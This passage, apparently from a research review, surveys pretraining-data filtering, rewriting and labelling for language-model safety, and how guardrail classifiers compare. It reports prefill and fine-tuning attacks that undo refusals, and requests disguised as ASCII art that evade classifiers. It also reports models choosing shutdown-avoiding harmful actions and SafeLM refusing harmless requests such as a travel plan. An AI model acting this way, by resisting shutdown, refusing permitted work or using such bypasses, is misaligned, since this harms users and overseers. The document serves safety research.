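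Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text as good or bad according to a preference score. Their models, with about 100 million parameters, wrote less toxic text than models that learned the same preference only in fine-tuning. Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of labelling toxicity in training text. MEDA adds a score, and INST adds an instruction in words. A weakly steered model outperformed both methods in the 4chan experiment.

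### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with several kinds of rewriting. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. To find harmful pages, they had an OpenAI model score about 10,000 samples for risk, from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained a small classifier on the scores. They then gave each document the higher of two scores, one from the classifier and one from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. One model they tested as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

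An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts and other formats that put the material in context. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. The rewritten text totaled more than 100 billion tokens.

The researchers had pages that scored 4 or 5 rewritten as dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They also had these dialogues turned into articles about the ethics of the request, and they call these articles moral education.

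Their label is a special token, the harmfulness tag, which they inserted at random positions in unsafe text, covering 5% of its length. The tag is also used in SafeBeam, a different way of generating text that keeps several partial drafts of an answer and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next in each one. SafeBeam drops the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest.

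### The filter-only model

To compare these treatments, Maini and colleagues gave the models nearly identical instruction training, which included harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse. The attack success rates below are for harmful requests made after this fine-tuning. The general score is the average on nine standard tests, which the researchers ran for only some of the mixtures.

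| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% | not reported |

The filter-only model did 5 points worse than the unfiltered one. General weakness probably isn't the cause, because the two models' general scores were almost equal. This makes the result easier to interpret than the detection results of Longpre and colleagues, where filtering also lowered performance on unrelated questions. The result also agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' few-shot attacks on two of these models, where the filtered model was easier to corrupt.

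The 5-point gap is modest evidence because Maini and colleagues give no error range for these rates, and another pretraining run might have produced a smaller gap or none. The test also measures how well refusals survive later training, which may differ from how well a model learns them. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, the fully treated model and a model with ordinary pretraining both had attack success rates near zero.

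The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. This is too strong, because the filter-only model did see harmful requests during instruction training. A narrower explanation is that the filter removed much of the text that explains why things are harmful. Keeping only pages that scored 0 removes far more than abuse and criminal advice; the Duluth page is one example. Ngo and colleagues found that a filter for hateful text disproportionately removes explanations and rebuttals of hatred, and the same may have happened here.

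Two more models would have helped to decide between these explanations. One would be trained on everything except the pages that scored 4 or 5, to show whether the damage comes from losing the worst text or the merely sensitive text. The other would be trained on unfiltered data plus the refusal dialogues and moral education text. Without this second model, we can't tell whether filtering contributed anything to the later gains.

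The additions also do more than preserve information, because refusal dialogues in pretraining are in effect extra refusal training. A model could benefit from them without understanding harm any better. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but its 5.1-point improvement is the smallest in the table. They added the materials in only one order, so the figures don't show what each would achieve by itself.

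The tags' effect seems to last only if they are introduced during pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in instruction training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text.

### When to introduce the rewritten text

If a model needs some exposure to harmful text, developers also have to choose when to introduce it. Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, compared models that got the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Each model was trained on 600 billion tokens.

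With ordinary text generation, the base model that trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. The safest base models got the new material after 20% or 60% of training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that got it after 20% had the best results. With SafeBeam, introducing the material from the start of training usually worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag marks.

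These results are only partly independent of the earlier study, because the two studies share researchers, data and model design. The later study shows that training on safe text alone does worse than training on safe text plus rewritten harmful text. It has no model trained on unfiltered text, so it can't confirm that filtering does worse than not filtering. The error ranges come from sampling answers repeatedly, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers pretrained the models again. The advantage of starting at 20% over starting immediately could therefore be chance.

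Safe-only training also reduced the model's factual knowledge in this study. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model that had the additions from the start scored 12.7% and the safe-only model scored 6.0%. In the earlier study, however, filtering hardly affected the score.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the end of pretraining. They took a one-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens and trained each of six copies on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages. Another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. After the same instruction training, all six refused harmful requests about equally often.

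The next stage, preference training for general helpfulness, lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate by an average of 32.2 points across three tests and the safety-text copy's by 24.0 points. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap, with drops of 16.9 points for the web-text copy and 6.1 points for the safety-text copy.

Another copy of the model was trained on discussions of how AI systems ought to behave. This text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, which is evidence against the idea that the model only memorized refusal phrases. Harmful examples presented with criticism seem to have given protection that statements of principle did not.

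When Lu and colleagues trained models on both safety text and filtered web text, refusals held up much better if the safety text came last. This may help explain the results of Sam and colleagues. Whichever of three starting times they used, they kept the rewritten material in the training data until the end of pretraining. Only the safe-only model, which did worst, finished without it.

The effect shrank as the added text became a smaller share of training. Adding the same 500 million tokens gave an advantage of 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of training, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about half a point after 4 trillion. A developer of a large model would need far more of this text than the experiment used for a similar effect.

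### Safety verdicts between passages

The harmfulness tag is an imprecise label because its position is random and it may come before the sentence that makes a page unsafe. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the 4chan experiment, used a more precise label in *Beyond Safe Data*. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words. After each segment, it inserts a verdict from a small safety classifier, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. A marker that ends the text follows each unsafe verdict, so the model also learns to stop there.

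The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters in this way on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They also included verdicts in the instruction data so that the models would keep judging their own answers in use. They compared these models with others that were pretrained on the same text without verdicts and had verdicts only in their instruction data. They then had both kinds of model classify answers as safe or unsafe.

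| Verdicts in | Unsafe answers caught (recall) | Flagged answers that were unsafe (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 80.4% | 97.8% | 88.2% |
| Pretraining and instruction training | 91.2% | 94.9% | 93.0% |

Including verdicts in pretraining therefore improved recognition but caused a few more false alarms. Since both models had read the same harmful text, the gain came from the labels and the practice they provided rather than from exposure. The study did not test how well a model pretrained on filtered text would classify answers. The gap narrowed as models grew, up to the largest size tested, 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer of a large model might add verdicts only late in pretraining.

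Better recognition did not lead to refusals by itself. In one attack, the researchers began the model's reply with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let it continue. The plain model complied 64.2% of the time, and a model with verdicts in pretraining but not in instruction training complied 65.5%. Verdicts in instruction training alone reduced the rate to 17.7%, and verdicts in both stages reduced it to 7.5%. Pretraining on labelled text seems to give the model an ability that it must then learn to use in post-training.

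The same attack succeeded 60.9% of the time against SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, so SafeLM resisted it hardly better than the plain model did. The comparison is imperfect because SafeLM had about six times as much pretraining and different instruction training. But it suggests that rewriting harmful text protects a model's refusals well against harmless fine-tuning and poorly against an attacker who writes the start of the answer.

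### Inferring what a filter removed

Li and colleagues also question whether removing harmful statements removes the knowledge in them. This is hard to test on real corpora because nobody knows everything they contain. If a filtered model answers a dangerous question, it may have inferred the answer, or the filter may have missed a page that contained it. The researchers therefore invented a small medical world, *MedSafetyWorld*, and wrote every fact in it themselves.

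The world has 10,000 made-up compounds and 1,500 outcomes, and some of the outcomes are unsafe. A compound or pair of compounds leads to an outcome, and a sentence can state this link forwards ("drug B leads to heart failure") or backwards ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). The researchers count only backward statements about unsafe outcomes as harmful, because a reader could learn from them how to cause an injury. The forward statements are warnings about side effects, which a patient may need.

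They then trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world's text, one of which left out the harmful backward statements. The model trained on that version refused direct requests for a way to cause an unsafe outcome, because instruction training had taught it to. But when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, it named a correct cause 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

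The model can't have guessed these answers. About 13 single compounds cause each outcome, so a random pick would be right about once in 750 attempts. It also can't have learned the answers from a page that escaped filtering, because the invented names occur nowhere else. It must have learned that drug B leads to heart failure, learned from the safe outcomes how to reverse such statements, and combined the two.

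Rewriting did worse than removal in this experiment. The researchers kept each harmful statement but described it as dangerous, which left the name of the compound in the text. The success rates were 43.0% when the researchers wrote the start of the reply and 62.0% after fine-tuning.

A stricter filter removed every statement that mentioned an unsafe outcome. Both attacks then almost always failed, but general accuracy fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The researchers attribute this fall to the model having too little data left to answer safe questions well. A simpler explanation is that the general test includes questions about side effects, which this model had never read about in pretraining. If the test weights its three kinds of question equally, and the model had been equally good at each, failing every side-effect question would by itself lower the score to about 49%, so the model may not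 have become worse at anything else. The fall does show that the filter removed useful warnings along with the harmful instructions.

Placing verdicts between passages gave the best compromise. With the harmful statements removed and verdicts added, the attacks succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, and general accuracy was 75.0%. The model could presumably still infer the harmful facts, but it usually stopped before stating them.

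Inferring the missing statements is much easier in the invented world than it would be for real weapons. Each missing statement is the reverse of one that remains, and the model read most of the remaining ones in more than a thousand wordings. Making a real weapon takes many steps, some of which may never appear in print. Real knowledge filters also delete whole documents rather than sorting sentences by direction, so they are closer to the stricter filter in the invented world.

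The invented world could also understate the problem. These models were tiny and had only one kind of fact to work with, while a large model has read a great deal of ordinary science related to the deleted text and can reason in many steps. The experiment shows that a model can rebuild a deleted statement from harmless ones, but not how often this would happen with a real corpus, which depends on how much related text the filter leaves in.

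### Text about how AI systems behave

The choice between removing bad examples and adding good ones also arises for text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI systems make a model more likely to misbehave. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models answered 4,174 questions about situations where an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

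The unfiltered base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, as about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. Adding the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly raised it to 51%.

The added documents described situations like those in the main questions, so the models could have learned the expected answers. On questions the researchers wrote no documents for, the rate was still only 6% with good examples, compared with 40% for the unfiltered model and 22% for the filtered one. But stories about a virtuous AI in an ordinary plot helped much less, so the benefit may not extend far beyond the kind of situation described.

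Filtering helped here, unlike in the work of Maini and colleagues. One reason may be that this test has a base model predict what an AI would do, which is close to checking how its training text describes AI systems. The test measures a tendency to behave badly, and removing examples of bad behavior is a natural way to weaken that tendency. Maini and colleagues instead give the model harmful requests from someone else, and it has to notice what is wrong with them.

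The filter also removed most discussion of AI, not only the bad examples, and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it rejects it, so they still include the bad behavior, just as a rewritten page about lynching still describes a lynching.

The models' ranking changed after post-training. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, and the model given extra bad examples 21%. The model given good examples still did best, at 9%. That bad examples worked better than filtering resembles the result of the 4chan experiment, in which a model trained on more toxic text became easier to correct.

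The resemblance is limited. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of base training, the model still chose the harmful action more than 42% of the time after post-training. The bad examples helped only when they were spread throughout pretraining, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. They trained one model for each mixture.

### What these methods cost

Labelling and rewriting take much more computation than O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter did. Li and colleagues needed about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that much text would take only about 900 GPU-hours, judging by the 20,000 used for each model in *Alignment Pretraining*. Labelling may have taken more computation than training, although the same system also wrote optional hints with a larger model, and producing verdicts alone may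 take less.

The cost of labelling depends on the size of the corpus, so it matters less for a large model. For a model a hundred times as big, trained on the same text, labelling would be a few percent of the total cost. Rewriting costs more per token because a language model has to write the new text. A developer can reduce the cost by adding such material late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, about 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of base training gave most of the benefit of ten times as many spread throughout.

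Over-refusal is harder to assess because the reported results conflict. The introduction to *Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but the paper's own test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found an improvement. SafeLM answered 88.7% of the everyday requests from Li and colleagues helpfully, compared with 93.7% for their plain model. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that this would not be culturally appropriate, and to help advertise diapers.

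The rewritten text may not be the cause, since SafeLM's instruction training also differed. Sam and colleagues found that models given the rewritten material earlier were slightly more likely to answer harmless requests under ordinary generation, but slightly less likely under SafeBeam. The model with verdicts between passages answered 96.0% of everyday requests helpfully.

The safety text used by Lu and colleagues had a clearer drawback. It made the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless borderline ones, and the answers differed little in harmfulness when scored by a separate classifier. The text had preserved a general readiness to refuse, which is of limited use to a developer who wants selective refusals. None of these studies tested harmless questions about a hazardous science.

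For text about weapons, the most serious drawback is that dangerous facts can remain in the training data. Maini and colleagues wanted their rewriting to preserve factual content, which suits the history of lynching but not a method of growing a dangerous virus. Putting a warning before the method would teach the model the method as well as its danger. The refusal dialogues can avoid this problem by leaving out the answer.

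A company that keeps its weights private can guard harmful knowledge with refusals, SafeBeam or a check on the model's verdicts. Anyone who downloads the weights can turn these safeguards off, as they can the special token in Token Inoculation. Li and colleagues tested their verdicts without developer control over fine-tuning or how the model is run. After harmless fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from zero to 20.75%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it was 79.5%, compared with 7% when the developer kept control. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data is harder than turning off these safeguards, as the retraining of the filtered biology models showed.

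A developer can treat different kinds of text differently. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests adding good examples, putting natural accounts of bad behavior in context, and filtering out selected harmful material. That would mean rewriting or labelling abusive text and removing the technical details of weapons. Abusive text can stay in some form because a model has to recognize abuse and the text contains few secrets. No one has yet pretrained a model on such a mixture and tested whether it refuses hazardous biology requests more selectively than a model whose data was only filtered.

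## Released models and safety classifiers

Few developers say how much harmful text they leave in their pretraining data, or why. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta said it left toxic text in so that the model would suit more uses, such as classifying hate speech, and so that filtering would not accidentally erase some demographic groups. It also expected the chat version to need fewer examples in safety training. Because it left this text in, Meta warned against deploying the base model without considerable safety tuning.

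Experiments by Longpre and colleagues from the same year support the point about hate speech, and Welbl and colleagues had already documented the harm to text about minorities. The claim about safety training has less evidence. Meta reports that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples, but it gives no figures, and the papers it cites mostly concern other questions. One of them, by Korbak and colleagues, found that models learned to avoid toxic text better in pretraining than in fine-tuning alone, which does not support leaving the task to fine-tuning. The best later evidence for Meta's claim is the 4chan experiment, which used models of about a billion parameters.

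Meta also suspected that light filtering had made its base models more toxic. On ToxiGen prompts, 21% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's continuations were toxic, compared with 15% for the rival Falcon 7B. But the figure for the larger Falcon 40B was 23%, so the gap between the two Falcon models was wider than the gap between Falcon 7B and Llama 2. Meta's data may not have been very toxic either. A classifier rated only about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic, but it averaged scores over each document's lines, so it could miss one hateful paragraph in a long page.

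Llama 2-Chat refused some harmless prompts even though Meta had not filtered toxic text from its pretraining data. It almost never refused ordinary requests by mistake, but it did so much more often on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, where a word such as "bomb" could trigger a refusal. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) found that its refusals of harmless prompts were most common when the prompt contained a Muslim name, at 22% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest. Meta had kept toxic text partly to avoid disadvantaging some groups, but the chat model still disadvantaged them, probably because of its safety training.

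Meta's statement describes one model from 2023, and other developers have made different choices. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, also surveys what was known about several models' data. It reports that Google's PaLM 2 used control tokens for toxicity, which are labels like the ones Korbak and colleagues used. The developers of Apertus deleted the most toxic 5% of documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* briefly mentions filters for sexual content and personal data.

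### Classifiers built on language models

Meta fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into the first Llama Guard, a safety classifier, or guardrail, that checks users' requests or another model's answers for harm. According to *TRACE* (2026), the first Llama Guard had 13,997 training examples and ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma 2, had 10,500, while Qwen3Guard, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, had 1.19 million. A guardrail with only around 10,000 examples presumably learns most of what it knows about harm in pretraining, so filtering the pretraining data could affect it more than a guardrail with many more examples.

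OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the most relevant case, because OpenAI had filtered CBRN content out of the pretraining data of its base model, gpt-oss. The classifier reasons about whether a text breaks a written policy supplied by the user. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and get every label right. The larger safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model of the same size and 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore able to make a competitive general classifier despite the CBRN filter, but the report gives no separate result for CBRN content.

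No one appears to have compared its CBRN detection with that of a classifier known to have an unfiltered base. In the closest test, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) evaluated 24 systems on harmful requests (100 for each kind of harm) and 23 on harmful answers. The table shows the share that some of these systems caught.

| System | Base model | CBRN requests | CBRN answers | Hate speech |
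|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-20b | 97.4% | 98.2% | 71.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | – | 66.5% | 86.9% | 66.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | – | 99.4% | 99.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen 3 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Llama 3.1 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | 77.4% | 95.0% | 42.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Gemma 2 | 58.0% | 22.0% | 3.0% |

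The gpt-oss-safeguard model did about as well on CBRN requests as the best of the other models, so filtering its pretraining data did not leave it unable to recognize them. But the table can't show whether filtering made it less accurate, because it doesn't list which of the other models had filtered pretraining data. The safeguard model and gpt-oss-20b differ by 31 points on CBRN requests despite having the same pretraining, so something else must explain the gap, such as the extra training or the instructions each model received. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of all the requests and Waibl and colleagues left those out.

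The CBRN requests were also easy to recognize. The researchers excluded borderline cases, and one published example is an outright request for instructions on making a deadly biological weapon from microorganisms, which a model needs little biology to recognize. The harmless requests covered everyday topics, so a classifier could avoid false alarms even if it couldn't tell vaccine research from weapons research. Marshall and colleagues' prompts would be a harder test because they are divided into content that could contribute to a catastrophe, biomedical research with both good and bad uses, and related harmless biology.

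The policy complicates any comparison. *AprielGuard* (2025) points out that gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so its testers had to write one. A detailed biology policy could list dangerous techniques and so restore some of the information the filter removed, much as an abstract in the prompt helped the filtered biology models. Testing with a one-line policy would reveal more about what the classifier had learned in training. Instructions also affect other models' accuracy. In BELLS-O, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%, while one longer prompt lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

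A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two base models as classifiers on the same labelled examples, with a CBRN filter as the only difference in their pretraining. The biology models that O'Brien and colleagues released would suit this better than gpt-oss and an unfiltered version of it, if OpenAI released one, because they differ much more in biology knowledge. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still had about as much biology knowledge as its general ability would predict.

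### When the filter and the guardrail disagree

A company may select a model's training text with one system and check the model's answers with another. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, on the same web sentences as their four pretraining filters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

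The list of sexual words used to clean C4, the crudest of the four filters, agreed most with the guardrails. Its kappa was about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters, a list of slurs and two trained classifiers, agreed only weakly with any guardrail. The guardrails did not agree closely with each other either. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard's kappa with those two was only 0.34 and 0.30.

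Many disagreements between the filters and guardrails arise because they cover different kinds of content. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or about 1.5 to 4.2%. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers. Qwen3Guard often flagged politically sensitive text.

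All four filters passed a sentence advertising cannabis sweets, which Llama Guard and MD-Judge labeled unsafe and Qwen3Guard labeled controversial. The filters also passed a partisan claim that Democrats were using asylum to bring in voters, which all three guardrails labeled unsafe. A model trained on such text learns to write it, so the guardrail has to block it. This can work for drug advertisements if the guardrail is reliable. For politics, the guardrail may prevent the model from describing a viewpoint to users even though the model has learned it well.

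In the opposite case, the classifier used to clean the Dolma corpus flagged a sentence about doctors scraping a wart to see the blood clots inside, while Llama Guard and MD-Judge labeled it safe. If a filter removed enough text like this, the guardrail would let a patient's question through to a model trained on little relevant text. The patient would get a poor answer instead of a refusal, so checking refusal rates would not reveal the problem.

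The two systems can also make the same mistake. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and the sexual word list showed a similar bias. If the word list were used to filter a model's training data, the model would be trained on less text about transgender people, and Llama Guard would then block more of its output about them.

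Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so the effects on a model are inferences. They also gave the guardrails isolated web sentences as if users had typed them, although developers designed guardrails for requests and answers. A guardrail might judge an escort advertisement differently as part of a conversation. Still, the disagreement makes it risky to assume that a guardrail will catch whatever a filter missed, or that a filter has removed whatever a guardrail would block.

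### Why released models show so little

Released models can show what a filter does only if we know what each developer removed, and often nobody outside the company knows. *Dolma* reports that its researchers knew "next to nothing" about the pretraining data of Anthropic's Claude. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) sorts models by whether their developers filtered with rules or with other models, and by whether they labelled toxic text or added safe examples. These categories show what is common practice, but they don't distinguish a filter with a threshold of 0.95 from one with a threshold of 0.3, which deletes far more text.

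Post-training makes the effect of filtering even harder to isolate. Reflection, which developed Beam, ran four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and also gave it separate safety training. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these rates reflect all of this post-training as well as the light filtering of its pretraining data.

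Even a test of a single model may also measure the filters around it. When Waibl and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 100 requests about harming children, Google's own systems blocked about 42 of them before the model classified them. The researchers counted these blocks as correct detections. That makes sense for a customer choosing a product, but for studying pretraining data, it mixes the model's classifications with the effects of a separate filter.

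### A filtered model with an unfiltered classifier

If filtering does weaken recognition, a developer could avoid the problem by using two models. The public would talk to a model pretrained without hazardous biology, and a separate classifier, pretrained on unfiltered data, would check each request and answer. The classifier would need the hazardous knowledge to recognize danger, but it would return only a label, so users could not get a method from it. This would reconcile the advice of Longpre and colleagues, who wanted more toxic text in the pretraining data of models that detect toxicity, with the case for filtering the data of models that write for the public.

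The arrangement would help most when a user pastes in a hazardous paper, because an unfiltered classifier might recognize a danger that the filtered model misses. The two safeguards also fail in different ways. In BELLS-O, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of the requests disguised as ASCII art. But a disguise that gets past the classifier does not give the filtered model the biology knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that adversarial prompts did little to recover the filtered knowledge, especially when the test had no answer options.

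Building a classifier on an unfiltered model does not guarantee that it will work well. Wintermute and colleagues found that safeguards mostly respond to the wording of a request, and they expect screening to move towards AI agents that reason about the biology itself. Such an agent would need to know the subject well, which is a reason not to build it on a model whose pretraining data was strictly filtered to remove that knowledge. It would also be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI already limits the cost of its internal reasoning classifier by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content it examines.

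No one appears to have tested this pairing against a single unfiltered model with the same classifier. That comparison would show how much the filter adds once a good classifier is in place and whether the filtered model's weaker recognition still matters.

Pairing a model with a safety classifier works only while the developer runs both. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that closed models usually come with content filters, while people who build on open models have to add their own. OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss documentation that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. A company may add them to protect its product, but somebody who downloads the weights to get help with a weapon will leave the classifier out. The main obstacle is then the gaps in the model's knowledge.

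Releasing a classifier built on an unfiltered model could expose the knowledge that the developer filtered out of the main model. The classifier still contains that knowledge, and further training could make it answer questions again. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier with public weights, as a chatbot because people could use it that way. It judged that its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. That reasoning would fail if the main model were filtered and the classifier's base model were not. A developer who wants an unfiltered classifier therefore has to keep its weights private, even if it releases the filtered model publicly.
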